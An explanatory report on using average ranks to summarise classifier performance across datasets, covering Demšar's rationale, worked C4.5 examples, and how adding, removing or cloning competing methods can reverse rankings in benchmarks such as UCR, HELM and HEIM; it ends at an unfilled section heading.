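# Average ranks across datasets: how they summarise classifier performance, and how the choice of competing methods changes them

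## How scores on many datasets become an average rank

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes, such as spam or not spam. Researchers who propose a new kind of classifier usually compare it with existing ones on many datasets, because performance on a single dataset is a poor guide to performance on others. They often summarise the results with the average rank. They rank the classifiers by performance on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and then average each classifier's ranks over all the datasets. The classifier with the lowest average rank is the best by this measure.

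Averaging ranks across datasets is easy to do and has statistical theory behind it. However, a classifier's average rank depends on which other classifiers are in the comparison, so adding or removing one classifier can reverse the order of two others even though their own results stay the same. How much this matters depends on what the average rank measures.

### The score table

In this report, a *method* is anything entered in such a comparison, whether a classifier, a learning algorithm or a finished model, and the *pool* is the set of methods entered. The score table has a column for each method and a row for each dataset. Each cell holds a *score*, the method's measured performance on that dataset, such as accuracy (the share of cases it classifies correctly) or error rate (the share it gets wrong).

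A score is usually itself an average over several rounds of training and testing on different portions of the data. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, the source of much present-day use of average ranks in machine learning, required only that the scores be reliable and, preferably, that all methods be evaluated on the same random samples. He treated the dataset as the unit of observation, so a comparison on 14 datasets has a sample size of 14, however many cases each dataset contains. He put the usual sample size well below 30.

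Researchers use this table to answer different questions. Demšar wanted to know whether a new method improves on older ones in general, rather than on one particular problem. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, asks which method is most likely to come first on an untried dataset. Brazdil and Soares (2000), in *A Comparison of Ranking Methods for Classification Algorithm Selection*, wanted to use past results to recommend a method for a new problem. All of them need to put the columns in order, so they must reduce each column to something they can compare.

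### Why not average the scores?

The obvious summary is the mean of each column. Demšar gave two reasons against it.

Demšar's first objection to averaging scores across datasets is that the scores may not be comparable, in which case their average is meaningless. He quoted Geoffrey Webb, who wrote in 2000 that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable".

When error rates are averaged across datasets, a few datasets with wide gaps between methods can decide the mean, even though nobody chose them for that role. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) lists two error rates for each of ten randomly chosen datasets: that of linear discriminant analysis, a simple method from the 1930s, and the lowest that Hand could find in the literature. On the Breast Wisconsin data the simple method's error rate was 0.038 and the lowest was 0.026,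 which is 46% more errors but a gap of only 0.012. On the Pima diabetes data the rates were 0.221 and 0.198, which is only 12% more errors, but the gap of 0.023 adds nearly twice as much to the difference in means. Over all ten datasets the mean error rates are 0.123 and 0.094, and three datasets (Segmentation, Vehicle and Satimage) account for nearly three quarters of the difference. The lowest rates come from various methods, but the same thing happens when only two classifiers are compared.

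The problem is worse when methods predict quantities, because the errors have units. Painsky gives the example of two datasets with typical squared errors of around 0.1 and 100. The first dataset has almost no effect on the average error.

Demšar's second reason is that a mean is sensitive to outliers. One excellent result can make up for mediocre results on nearly every other dataset, and one total failure can ruin the mean of a method that does fairly well on all the others. He granted that someone might want this behaviour, but thought that in general "we probably prefer classifiers that behave well on as many problems as possible". This is a preference, and someone for whom every error matters equally, and whose future cases will arrive in the same mix as the benchmark's, should prefer the mean error rate because it takes the size of the gaps into account. Few benchmarks have such a mix.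 Demšar also made an exception for related problems, such as records of one disease from several hospitals, where averaging is reasonable.

Several people had tried rescaling the scores to avoid this problem. Webb took the geometric mean of the ratio between two methods' scores. Demšar replied that this amounts to averaging the logarithms of the scores, so it is still an ordinary average, on another scale. Ratios also depend on whether results are written as accuracies or error rates. Accuracies of 0.99 and 0.98 have a ratio of 1.01, but the corresponding error rates, 0.01 and 0.02, differ by a factor of two.

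### What authors did in practice

Demšar went through five years of proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, from 1999 to 2003. Of 491 papers, 174 compared at least two classifiers by some performance score. He recorded how their authors drew an overall comparison from the table, if they did:

| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
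|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers comparing classifiers (number) | 19 | 45 | 25 | 31 | 54 |
| Any overall comparison (% of these) | 53 | 44 | 44 | 26 | 45 |
| Mean score over the datasets | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| t-test between two methods | 16 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| t-tests, one method against the others | 5 | 11 | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| t-tests, every pair of methods | 16 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Counts of wins, ties and losses | 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
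| Counts of significant wins and losses | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 6 |

In most years, more than half of the papers that compared classifiers used no formal procedure for an overall comparison, and the list of procedures does not include average ranks. Demšar warned that the figures are rough because some authors did not describe what they had done.

He inferred from the rarity of column means that the community found them meaningless. This inference is shaky. One paper in ten reported them in 2003, more than used any other single procedure that year, although the three kinds of t-test together were more common. His objections to column means also apply to the t-test. When run over datasets, it checks whether the average difference between two methods is further from zero than chance would explain, and that average difference equals the difference between the two column means. An author who ran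 this test therefore relied on the column means even without printing them.

Counting wins doesn't require a common scale across datasets, but it ignores how the losing methods placed. Painsky gives an example with three methods on five datasets. One method comes first once and second four times, while another comes first twice and third three times. The latter has more wins, even though it comes last on three of the five datasets. Ranks instead use the full order of the methods on each dataset.

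### Rank and average rank

On one dataset, a method's *rank* is its position in the pool, with 1 for the best score. Tied methods share the average of the positions they occupy, so two methods tied for second and third place both get 2.5. Put as a count, for method *j* on dataset *i*:

$$r_{ij} = 1 + (\text{number of methods that score better than } j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{number of other methods that tie with } j)$$

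The *average rank* is the mean of these positions over the *N* datasets:

$$R_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{ij}$$

A lower average rank is better. In a pool of *k* methods it lies between 1, for a method that wins on every dataset, and *k*, for one that always comes last. In Painsky's example, the method with one win and four second places has an average rank of 9/5 = 1.8, which is better than the 11/5 = 2.2 of the method with two wins and three third places, even though it has fewer wins.

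Demšar's own worked example compares four versions of C4.5, Ross Quinlan's program for growing decision trees, which classify a case by a chain of questions about its features. Two settings vary. One, *m*, is the smallest number of training examples that an end point of the tree may hold. The other, *cf*, is a confidence level that governs how much of the tree the program prunes away. The plain version fixes *m* at 0 and *cf* at 0.25. The other versions tune *m*, or *cf*, or both, by trying out a list of values on held-back parts of the training data. Demšar ran all four on 14 datasets with two classes each. His score was the AUC, the area under the ROC curve: the chance that the classifier places a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The left half of the table holds the scores and the right half the ranks:

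| Dataset | AUC, plain | AUC, *m* tuned | AUC, *cf* tuned | AUC, both tuned | Rank, plain | Rank, *m* tuned | Rank, *cf* tuned | Rank, both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.798 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.590 | 0.569 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.657 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
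| Ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.898 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.931 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.609 | 0.685 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | 0.866 | 0.875 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
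| Rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | 0.614 | 0.669 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.946 | 0.970 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average rank** | | | | | **3.143** | **2.000** | **2.893** | **1.964** |

On Iris, plain C4.5 is first and two versions tie for second, so each of those gets a rank of 2.5. On Mushroom all four versions have perfect scores and each gets 2.5, so that dataset doesn't separate them. (Voting shows two scores of 0.975 with different ranks, presumably because the ranks come from unrounded figures.) The ranks of plain C4.5 add up to 44, so its average rank is 44/14 = 3.143. The top two versions differ by only half a rank in total over the 14 datasets, with 27.5 for the version with both settings tuned and 28 for the version with only *m* tuned. The four totals add up to 140 because the ranks on each dataset add up to 1 +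 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

Demšar commented that "average ranks by themselves provide a fair comparison of the algorithms", then tested whether gaps of this size could be due to chance. The column means in this table are 0.805, 0.820, 0.809 and 0.827, which put the four versions in the same order as the average ranks.

Mean accuracy and average rank can order methods differently. *CADENCE* (2026) introduces a method for classifying time series (sequences of measurements such as heartbeats or sensor readings) and reports both summaries over 109 datasets. The new method has the second-highest mean accuracy, 0.8864, but among the seven methods with the highest mean accuracy it is only fifth by average rank, at 8.26. Because that average is above seven, the ranking must include more than those seven methods.

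### The case for ranks

The best argument for ranks is that they need no common scale. Ranking methods on a dataset requires only knowing which scores are better than which. Rewriting accuracy as error rate, or taking logarithms, changes the ratios between scores but leaves every rank as it was. Ranks can also be averaged across different kinds of task. TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets in table form, has 200 classification tasks, which its protocol scores by accuracy, and 100 regression tasks (predicting a quantity), which it scores by root mean squared error. There is no sensible way to average accuracies with root mean squared errors, but a method's ranks on all 300 datasets can be averaged, and *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, lists average rank for this collection.

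Ranks also limit how much one dataset can affect the comparison. In the C4.5 table, suppose that the version with both settings tuned had scored 0.5 on the Adult data, the level of guessing, instead of 0.798. Its mean AUC would drop from 0.827 to 0.806, and it would fall from first place to third. Its rank on Adult would go from 1 to 4 and its average rank from 1.964 to 2.179, which would put it second. The order by mean AUC is so sensitive because the four means lie within 0.022 of each other, and this one failure lowers a mean by nearly that much. Because a rank cannot be worse than last, one dataset can shift an average rank by at most (*k* − 1)/*N*, here 3/14 or about 0.21, however bad the score. The mean has no such limit for errors measured in units, such as squared errors.

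Each dataset therefore has equal weight in the average rank, apart from ties. Wide gaps alone cannot make a few datasets supply most of the difference, as three did in Hand's figures. But ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps, so a win by 0.001 and a win by 0.1 both count as one position. Whether this is a drawback or a benefit depends on whether one shares Demšar's preference for methods that do well on as many problems as possible.

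Average ranks are also easy to read. An average rank of 1.964 among four methods means roughly "second on a typical dataset", which a reader can understand without knowing the datasets. If all four methods were equivalent, each would be expected to average 2.5, the midpoint. Painsky, who goes on to criticise average ranks, attributes their wide use largely to their simplicity and ease of interpretation. This seems right, and it probably explains more of their popularity than the statistical arguments do.

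### From Friedman to present benchmarks

In 1937 the economist Milton Friedman proposed replacing measurements with ranks to avoid the assumption of normally distributed data in the analysis of variance, the standard test for differences among several means. He ranked the treatments within each block of observations and compared their average ranks. The calculation above is the same, with methods as the treatments and datasets as the blocks.

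As far as Demšar knew, David Hull was the first to apply distribution-free tests of this kind to classifiers, in work on document retrieval in 1994. Brazdil and Soares later compared three ways of turning past results into a recommended order of algorithms: average ranks, ratios of success rates, and counts of significant wins. They left out one dataset at a time, built the recommended order from the rest, and measured how well it correlated with the true order on the one left out. Average ranks and success rate ratios both did better than significant wins. This is decent evidence that average ranks carry over to new datasets better than significant wins do, though it does not favour them over ratios. Brazdil and Soares did not test whether the algorithms themselves differed significantly, since they only wanted a recommendation. Demšar combined average ranks with significance testing by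 applying Friedman's test to them, and he plotted them along a line in a diagram that marks which differences are too small to be significant.

Henderson and Fulcher (2026), in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, write that a large volume of work on time-series classification has adopted this approach of averaging the ranks over a standard archive of problems, placing the methods on the diagram, and testing the pairs. They did not use it in their own study because they wanted to know which problems each method does well on, and an average over all the problems hides that.

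Studies of tabular data now tend to report average ranks alongside other summaries. *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, offers average rank as one of several ways to order its leaderboard. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) reports that by June 2026 this leaderboard covered 27 models on 51 datasets and showed five summaries. The main one was the Elo rating, a strength score fitted to pairwise wins and losses. In *RamanBench*, Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared 28 models on 77 datasets of Raman spectra, light measurements that chemists use to identify substances. They chose a normalised score and an Elo rating as their primary summaries because raw scores are not comparable across tasks, and added average rank for completeness.

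When each dataset has several runs or splits, the ranking can depend on whether scores are averaged before methods are ranked. Demšar ranked scores that he had already averaged over repeated runs. *TabPFN-3* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for tables, ranks the methods on each train-test split separately and then averages the ranks. For example, if method A has accuracies of 0.81, 0.81 and 0.60 on three splits of a dataset and method B has 0.80 on all three, averaging the scores first puts B ahead, 0.80 to 0.74, but ranking first puts A ahead, with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67.

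The other choice is how to handle missing scores, since a method without a score has no rank. TabArena fills in the score of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) at its default settings, as a mild penalty for models that cannot run on every dataset. Another option is to leave the method out of the pool. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on the next model in the TabPFN series, does this in one of its two comparisons. On 274 TALENT datasets, TabPFN-3.5 has the best average rank, 2.95, ahead of TabPFN-3 at 4.48 and TabICLv2 at 5.35. The second comparison uses 337 datasets, including larger ones for which TabICLv2 has no results. It drops TabICLv2 and uses older kinds of baseline, and TabPFN-3.5 has an average rank of 2.13 and TabPFN-3 has 3.20. Both models improve by more than half a position, but the datasets and the pool changed together, so we cannot tell from these figures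 how much of the improvement comes from removing strong competitors.

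## Why a method's average rank depends on the other methods

A method's rank on a dataset depends on how many competitors do better, so changing the competitors can change its average rank. Rearranging the formula for the average rank shows how much each competitor adds to it.

### A sum over competitors

Let $W(C,A)$ be the share of datasets on which method C beats method A, with a tie counting as half. The average rank counts the competitors ahead of A on each dataset and then averages these counts over the datasets. Taking one competitor at a time, and asking on what share of datasets it is ahead of A, gives the same total:

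$$R_A = 1 + \sum_{C \neq A} W(C,A)$$

Plain C4.5 has the worst average rank in Demšar's table of 14 datasets. The version with only *m* tuned beat it on ten datasets and tied with it on two, which makes 11 losses for plain C4.5 when each tie counts as half a loss. The same count is 7.5 against the version with only *cf* tuned and 11.5 against the version with both tuned. The total is 30, and 1 + 30/14 = 3.143, the average rank that Demšar reported.

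Adding a method never lowers another method's average rank, because no term in the sum is negative. It can change the order of the methods because it raises some average ranks more than others.

A method's mean win rate is the share of competitors it beats on a dataset, averaged over datasets. It also depends on which methods are compared. Without ties, a method with average rank *R* among *k* methods beats an average of *k* − *R* of its *k* − 1 competitors, so mean win rate and average rank always put the methods in the same order.

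### The gap between two methods

Subtracting B's sum from A's splits the gap between them into parts:

$$R_A - R_B = \big[W(B,A) - W(A,B)\big] + \sum_{C \neq A,B} \big[W(C,A) - W(C,B)\big]$$

A positive gap means B has the better average rank, since lower ranks are better. The first bracket compares A and B using only their own scores. Each additional method adds another bracket.

Most of what a third method does cancels out. If C beats both A and B on a dataset, both of them move down one place and the gap between them stays the same. If C loses to both, neither moves. C matters only when it lands between them, because it then pushes down the worse of the two and leaves the better one where it was. Without ties, C's bracket is therefore the share of datasets with the order B, C, A minus the share with the order A, C, B. Ties add some half steps:

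| Order on a dataset, best first | C's contribution to the gap, in places |
|---|---|
| B, C, A | +1 (favours B) |
| B ahead of A, and C ties with one of them | +½ |
| C above both or below both | 0 |
| A and B tie, C anywhere | 0 |
| A ahead of B, and C ties with one of them | −½ |
| A, C, B | −1 (favours A) |

In every row, C either leaves the gap in rank between A and B unchanged or widens it. Without ties, that gap is one plus the number of methods ranked between them. Comparing A and B by average rank is therefore like taking a weighted vote across datasets. Each dataset counts in favour of whichever of the two scores better on it, with a weight that depends on how many other methods score between them.

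Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, constructed a case in which these weights create a gap out of nothing. Five methods have the following accuracies, in per cent, on 20 datasets:

| Method | Datasets 1–10 | Datasets 11–20 | Average rank, A and B only | Average rank, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
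| C | 55 | 45 | | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | | 1.5 |

A and B each beat the other on ten datasets, by the same margin, and have the same mean accuracy. On the ten datasets where B wins, C, D and E all fall between them, so B finishes four places ahead of A. On the other ten, no method falls between them, so A finishes only one place ahead. B's average rank is therefore (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 places better than A's, although the two would tie if C, D and E were left out.

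Weighting datasets this way has some justification, because a win is probably large if many methods score between the winner and the loser. The number of methods in between is therefore a rough measure of the win's size, but its accuracy depends on how the other methods' scores are spread. In this example, both methods win by 30 points, but one win counts as four places and the other as one because three other methods scored between them on only one of the datasets.

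### What the pool cannot do

Adding a baseline that loses to both A and B on every dataset doesn't change the gap between their average ranks, and neither does adding a method that beats both on every dataset. A poor average rank doesn't guarantee that a baseline loses on every dataset. For example, plain C4.5 has the worst average rank in Demšar's table but comes first on two datasets.

If A beats B on every dataset, A has the better average rank whichever other methods are in the pool. The other methods can change how far apart A and B rank on each dataset, but not which of them ranks higher. This property is called Pareto efficiency in voting theory, and *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) lists it among the desirable conditions for a benchmark.

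When both methods win on some datasets, the number of other methods limits how far the pool can move the gap. Let *a* be the share of datasets on which A beats B, and *b* the share on which B beats A. The worst case for A is that every third method lands between the two wherever B wins, and never does so where A wins. With *n* third methods, the gap is then

$$R_A - R_B = b - a + n\,b$$

B moves ahead when this is positive, which means *n* is greater than (*a* − *b*)/*b*. A method that beats B on 90 datasets and loses on 10 therefore stays ahead with fewer than eight additional methods, and at worst ties with eight. A method that wins six and loses four can fall behind when just one method is added, since (6 − 4)/4 is only 0.5.

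### Weakened copies

The worst case for A looks contrived, because it needs a third method that does well where B does well and yet never gets in B's way. But a slightly worse version of B does precisely this. Suppose that A beats B on six of ten datasets. Now add C, a weakened copy that always finishes just below B:

| | Order before | Order after adding C |
|---|---|---|
| Six datasets | A, B | A, B, C |
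| Four datasets | B, A | B, C, A |
| **Average rank of A** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| **Average rank of B** | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Average rank of C** | | 2.6 |

Adding C moves B ahead of A, although neither has a new score on any dataset. B's average rank is still 1.6, because C never beats it. A's average rank worsens from 1.4 to 1.8, because C beats A on the four datasets where B does. Each of B's wins over A now puts it two ranks ahead, while each of A's wins over B still puts it one rank ahead.

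Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, describe the same mechanism for variants of a classifier that have fewer parameters or different tuning. They write that the weaker variant improves the original's average rank, but the improvement is only relative to the other methods in the pool.

This can happen without any intent to manipulate. Benavoli and colleagues give a realistic example, which they credit to an anonymous reviewer. A researcher compares a new algorithm, A₀, and some weaker variations of it, A₁ to Aₖ, with an existing algorithm, B. On datasets where B is better than A₀, the order is B, A₀, A₁, …, Aₖ, so A₀ trails B by one place. On datasets where A₀ is better, all its variations also beat B, so A₀ leads B by *k* + 1 places. Papers on new methods often include such variations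 to show how much each component contributes.

If the pool contains only A₀, B and the *k* variations, A₀ has a better average rank than B when it beats B on more than 1/(*k* + 2) of the datasets. This threshold is a half with no variations, a third with one, and a fifth with three.

Seen from the side of the method that is losing, the same arithmetic gives the number of copies needed to overturn a lead. B overtakes A when

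$$k > \frac{\text{A's wins} - \text{B's wins}}{\text{B's wins}}$$

If A beats B on 90 datasets and loses on 10, adding eight copies of B (80/10) brings the two methods level, and a ninth puts B ahead. A's average rank starts at 1.10 and rises to 1.90 with eight copies and 2.00 with nine, while B's stays at 1.90. If the pool already contains other methods, the gap to close is the current difference in average rank, and each copy reduces it by *b*, the fraction of datasets on which B beats A. Two methods near the top of a large table may be only a few tenths of a place apart, so one copy can be enough there even if a two-method contest would need several.

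The result is well known in the study of elections, where voters correspond to datasets and candidates to methods. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example with 100 voters under the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked below it on each ballot, and so orders candidates the same way as their average ranks. Candidate *a* beats *b* by 62 votes to 38. When a clone of *b* is added just below *b* on every ballot, *b* leads *a* by 138 points to 124. The paper also proves that clones can overturn a lead of any size, provided that at least one voter prefers *b*.

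The same argument applies when B has several competitors. Each copy of B pushes every other method down one place on each dataset where B beats it. With enough copies, B therefore overtakes every method that it beats on at least one dataset, so it ranks first unless some method never loses to it. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014), in *Cloning in Elections*, call a candidate *Pareto undominated* if, against each rival, at least one voter prefers it. This condition is very easy to meet in a benchmark with dozens of datasets.

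#### How good a copy has to be

C must be only slightly worse than B, the method it copies. If C is so weak that it ranks below A even on datasets where B beats A, it no longer falls between them, and adding it doesn't improve B's average rank relative to A's.

To help B, the copy C must also be worse than B fairly reliably. Suppose that there are no ties, that C scores so close to B that A never comes between them, and that C beats B on a share *q* of the datasets where A beats B and on the same share of those where B beats A. If A beats B on a share *a* of all datasets and B beats A on a share *b*, C lands between them on a share *b*(1 − *q*) in B's favour and on a share *aq* in A's favour. Since *a* + *b* = 1, B's net gain in average rank over A is *b* − *q*, so the copy helps B only if it beats B less often than B beats A. In the example with ten datasets, a copy that beat B one time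 in ten would shift the gap by 0.3 in B's favour and overturn A's lead of 0.2, but a copy that beat B three times in ten would shift it by only 0.1 and leave A in front.

If a copy is exactly as good as B, chance decides which of them ranks higher, so *q* = 0.5. Adding the copy then puts B further behind A if B is already losing to A. An improved successor that beats B everywhere widens the gap most, because it ranks between A and B wherever A wins. In the ten-dataset example, it would leave A's average rank at 1.8 and raise B's to 2.6. Publishing a better version of a method therefore pushes the old version further behind its rivals.

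Elkind and colleagues draw a related distinction for elections, between cloning a candidate in a way that works however voters order the clones and cloning that works only for some orders. The distinction matters because a campaign manager who recruits a similar candidate usually cannot control how voters will order the two. A researcher has more control over the order, since it is easy to make a program slightly worse. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) multiplied every error of an entry by 1.000001, which was enough to make a copy that could reorder the top ten of GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard for forecasting models.

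#### Related methods as accidental copies

A third method is rarely an exact copy of another method in the comparison, but related methods tend to do well and badly on the same datasets. If B beats A on a dataset, a weaker method related to B probably beats A there too.

*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) argues that this is the normal situation for language models. Developers usually release a new model in several similarly trained sizes, and the larger ones tend to be better at everything. When a small sibling enters the comparison, the large one beats it on nearly every test, while other models beat it on only some. The paper's example is HELM, a suite of language-model tests that used the mean win rate at the time. Its top two models changed places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a smaller sibling of one of them.

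Zhang and Hardt's illustration, which they present as a case of an irrelevant model changing the order, turns out to have the same structure. Their first table has three models and nine tasks, and they then add a fourth model:

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order of four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5–7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8–9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Model 4 ranks directly below model 2 on every task, like a weakened copy of it. Before model 4 is added, models 1 and 2 tie with an average rank of 1.89. Afterwards, model 2 still has 1.89 but model 1 has 2.22. The tie itself depended on model 3. Model 1 beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks, so it would lead by a third of a place if only those two were compared. Model 3 cancels that lead by ranking between them on tasks 5 to 7, where model 2 beats model 1. Model 4 ranks between them on the same three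 tasks, which puts model 2 a third of a place ahead.

#### Deliberate copies

A developer could also exploit this effect. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* points out that a developer could lift a model to the top by entering many near-duplicates of it, each with one wrong sentence per test, though the paper's authors did not expect anyone to do this. Readers would easily notice nine near-duplicates in a published table, but a single one would look like an ordinary ablation, a version with a component removed to measure what that component adds.

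This dependence on the pool qualifies a finding that favours rank-based summaries. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on, in effect cheating, to bring a given model to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the median model needed 22 tasks under the mean win rate and 13 under the mean score. However, the calculation keeps the pool fixed at 4,507 models. A developer who enters weakened copies of a model can raise its mean win rate without a better score on any task, whereas the copies would not help under the mean score. The paper acknowledges the dependence on the pool and reports that HELM Capabilities used the mean score in 2025 partly for this reason.

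### Removing the worst method from Demšar's table

Removing a method takes out its contribution to the gap in average rank between every two remaining methods, so it can change their order as easily as adding a method can. Demšar's comparison of four versions of C4.5 is an example with real scores. The version with both settings tuned has an average rank 0.036 better than the version with only *m* tuned, and plain C4.5 is last. Someone might well leave plain C4.5 out because the question is now which kind of tuning to use.

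If plain C4.5, the worst method in the table, is left out, the top two methods tie. Each has ranks that add up to 25 over the 14 datasets, an average of 1.786, while the version with only *cf* tuned averages 2.429. The overall winner's lead therefore depended on including plain C4.5.

The gap in the full table was half a place in total, and it breaks down as follows:

| Part of the gap | Places in favour of both tuned | Places in favour of *m* tuned |
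|---|---|---|
| Two-method comparison (three further datasets tie) | 6 | 5 |
| Version with *cf* tuned lands between them | 2 | 3 |
| Plain C4.5 ties with one of them | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8.5** | **8** |

When only the top two methods are compared, the version with both settings tuned leads the version with only *m* tuned by one dataset. Adding the version with only *cf* tuned cancels that lead. The remaining half place comes from the lung cancer data, where plain C4.5 and the version with only *m* tuned tie at 0.583, behind the version with both tuned. If plain C4.5 had scored 0.582 there, the top two would have tied in the full table, and if it had scored 0.584, the gap between them would have doubled.

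Much of the gap between the bottom two methods in the table also comes from the other methods in the comparison. The version with only *cf* tuned has an average rank 0.25 better than plain C4.5, which is a total of 3.5 places over the 14 datasets. When only these two are compared, it wins seven datasets to six, which accounts for one of those places. The other 2.5 come from how the two rank relative to the two better versions.

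Adding a weakened copy of the *m*-tuned version would change the average ranks of the top two much more than the removal did. A copy scoring 0.001 lower on every dataset would have placed between the top two on the five datasets where the *m*-tuned version beats the version with both settings tuned, and on no others. The *m*-tuned version would have kept its average rank of 2.000 and won the comparison, because the version with both settings tuned would have gone from 1.964 to 2.321.

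## Rank reversals in real benchmarks and how to test for them

Most of the reversals described so far come from constructed tables, or from a comparison of four versions of one program in which the top two average ranks differed by only 0.036. Reversals also happen between unrelated methods in large benchmarks, but it is harder to say how often, because the studies that found them mostly chose pools of methods in which a reversal was likely.

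### Exchanging one time-series classifier for another

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues took the published accuracies of 24 time-series classifiers on 108 datasets from the UCR archive, the standard collection in that field. In one example, they compared two strong methods: InceptionTime, which uses deep neural networks, and DrCIF, a forest of decision trees that works on features of intervals within each series. InceptionTime had the better average rank when the pool included ResNet, a weaker neural network. When they replaced ResNet with STSF, a weaker interval method, DrCIF moved ahead and the difference between the two became statistically significant, although neither method's scores had changed.

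ResNet and STSF seem to have acted as accidental weakened copies, with ResNet helping InceptionTime and STSF helping DrCIF, the stronger methods of their types. The exchange changed two things at once, but a single addition was enough to reverse the order of InceptionTime and DrCIF, unless the two tie exactly in the pool with neither ResNet nor STSF. If DrCIF leads in that pool, adding ResNet alone puts InceptionTime ahead. If InceptionTime leads, adding STSF alone puts DrCIF ahead.

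Their other demonstration uses simulated copies. They made a weakened version of DrCIF by taking a weighted average of its accuracy and that of Catch22, a much simpler method, on each dataset. They did the same for TS-CHIEF, another forest method. The real TS-CHIEF ranked ahead of the real DrCIF when the pool contained the weakened TS-CHIEF, but behind it when the pool contained the weakened DrCIF instead.

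A copy made this way has an accuracy between the original's and Catch22's, so it beats the original only on datasets where Catch22 does. A real variant, such as the same program with fewer parameters, also differs from the original by chance. It will therefore beat the original more often and improve the original's average rank less. Swapping ResNet for STSF is better evidence of what happens in practice, because it involves only real methods that someone might include. But Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues selected the pools to show that reversals are possible, and two examples are too few to estimate how often they happen.

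### Searching for the most disruptive pool

Zhang and Hardt measured how much the order of the leading models could change if someone chose the other models in the pool to disrupt it. They used eleven benchmarks that rank models by mean win rate: one for code generation, three versions of HELM (accuracy, fairness and robustness), and seven from HEIM, a suite for image-generation models. The HELM benchmarks each have 67 models and 14 or 16 tasks, and the HEIM benchmarks each have 26 models and between 7 and 60 tasks.

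For each benchmark they ranked the top 20% of models against each other only, then searched the remaining 80% for a subset that would disturb that order as much as possible when added to the pool. HELM has 13 leading models and 54 others, which allow about 18 quadrillion subsets, too many to try them all. Their program instead gave each outside model a probability of being included and adjusted the probabilities step by step to reverse as many pairs of leading models as it could.

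They measured the share of pairs among the leading models that changed order, and the largest move by any one model as a fraction of the largest possible move. On the HEIM benchmark that automatically scores how images look, the top 20% is five models. Four of the ten pairs (40%) changed order, and the largest move was two places out of a possible four (0.5). On more than half of the eleven benchmarks, the largest move was at least 0.5.

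Zhang and Hardt describe these figures as lower bounds, because the search may have missed a worse subset. The bounds apply to the worst case and give little indication of what a typical addition would do, since the search picked models precisely because they disturbed the order. The figures do establish that entries already published on these leaderboards can cause large reversals, without any invented copies.

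Benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more about the order of models also tended to be more sensitive. The correlation between disagreement and the share of pairs reversed was 0.61, and the correlation between disagreement and the largest move was 0.50. Some link has to exist, because adding models cannot reverse a pair when every task agrees on its order. Zhang and Hardt also built an artificial benchmark with random scores for 1,000 models on 100 tasks, and it was more sensitive than the general trend predicted. They attributed this to the large number of models available to add, and suggested that real rankings could become less stable as benchmarks accumulate models.

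They also tested seven benchmarks that order models by mean score. Adding a model cannot change another model's mean, so they instead replaced some of each task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task, which in effect gives the task less weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of language models on six tasks, 54% of the pairs changed order, against 11% on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. These percentages are not comparable with those for mean win rate, because the two tests changed the benchmarks in different ways and random answers could replace up to 99% of a task's correct ones.

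### Adding one model to HELM MMLU

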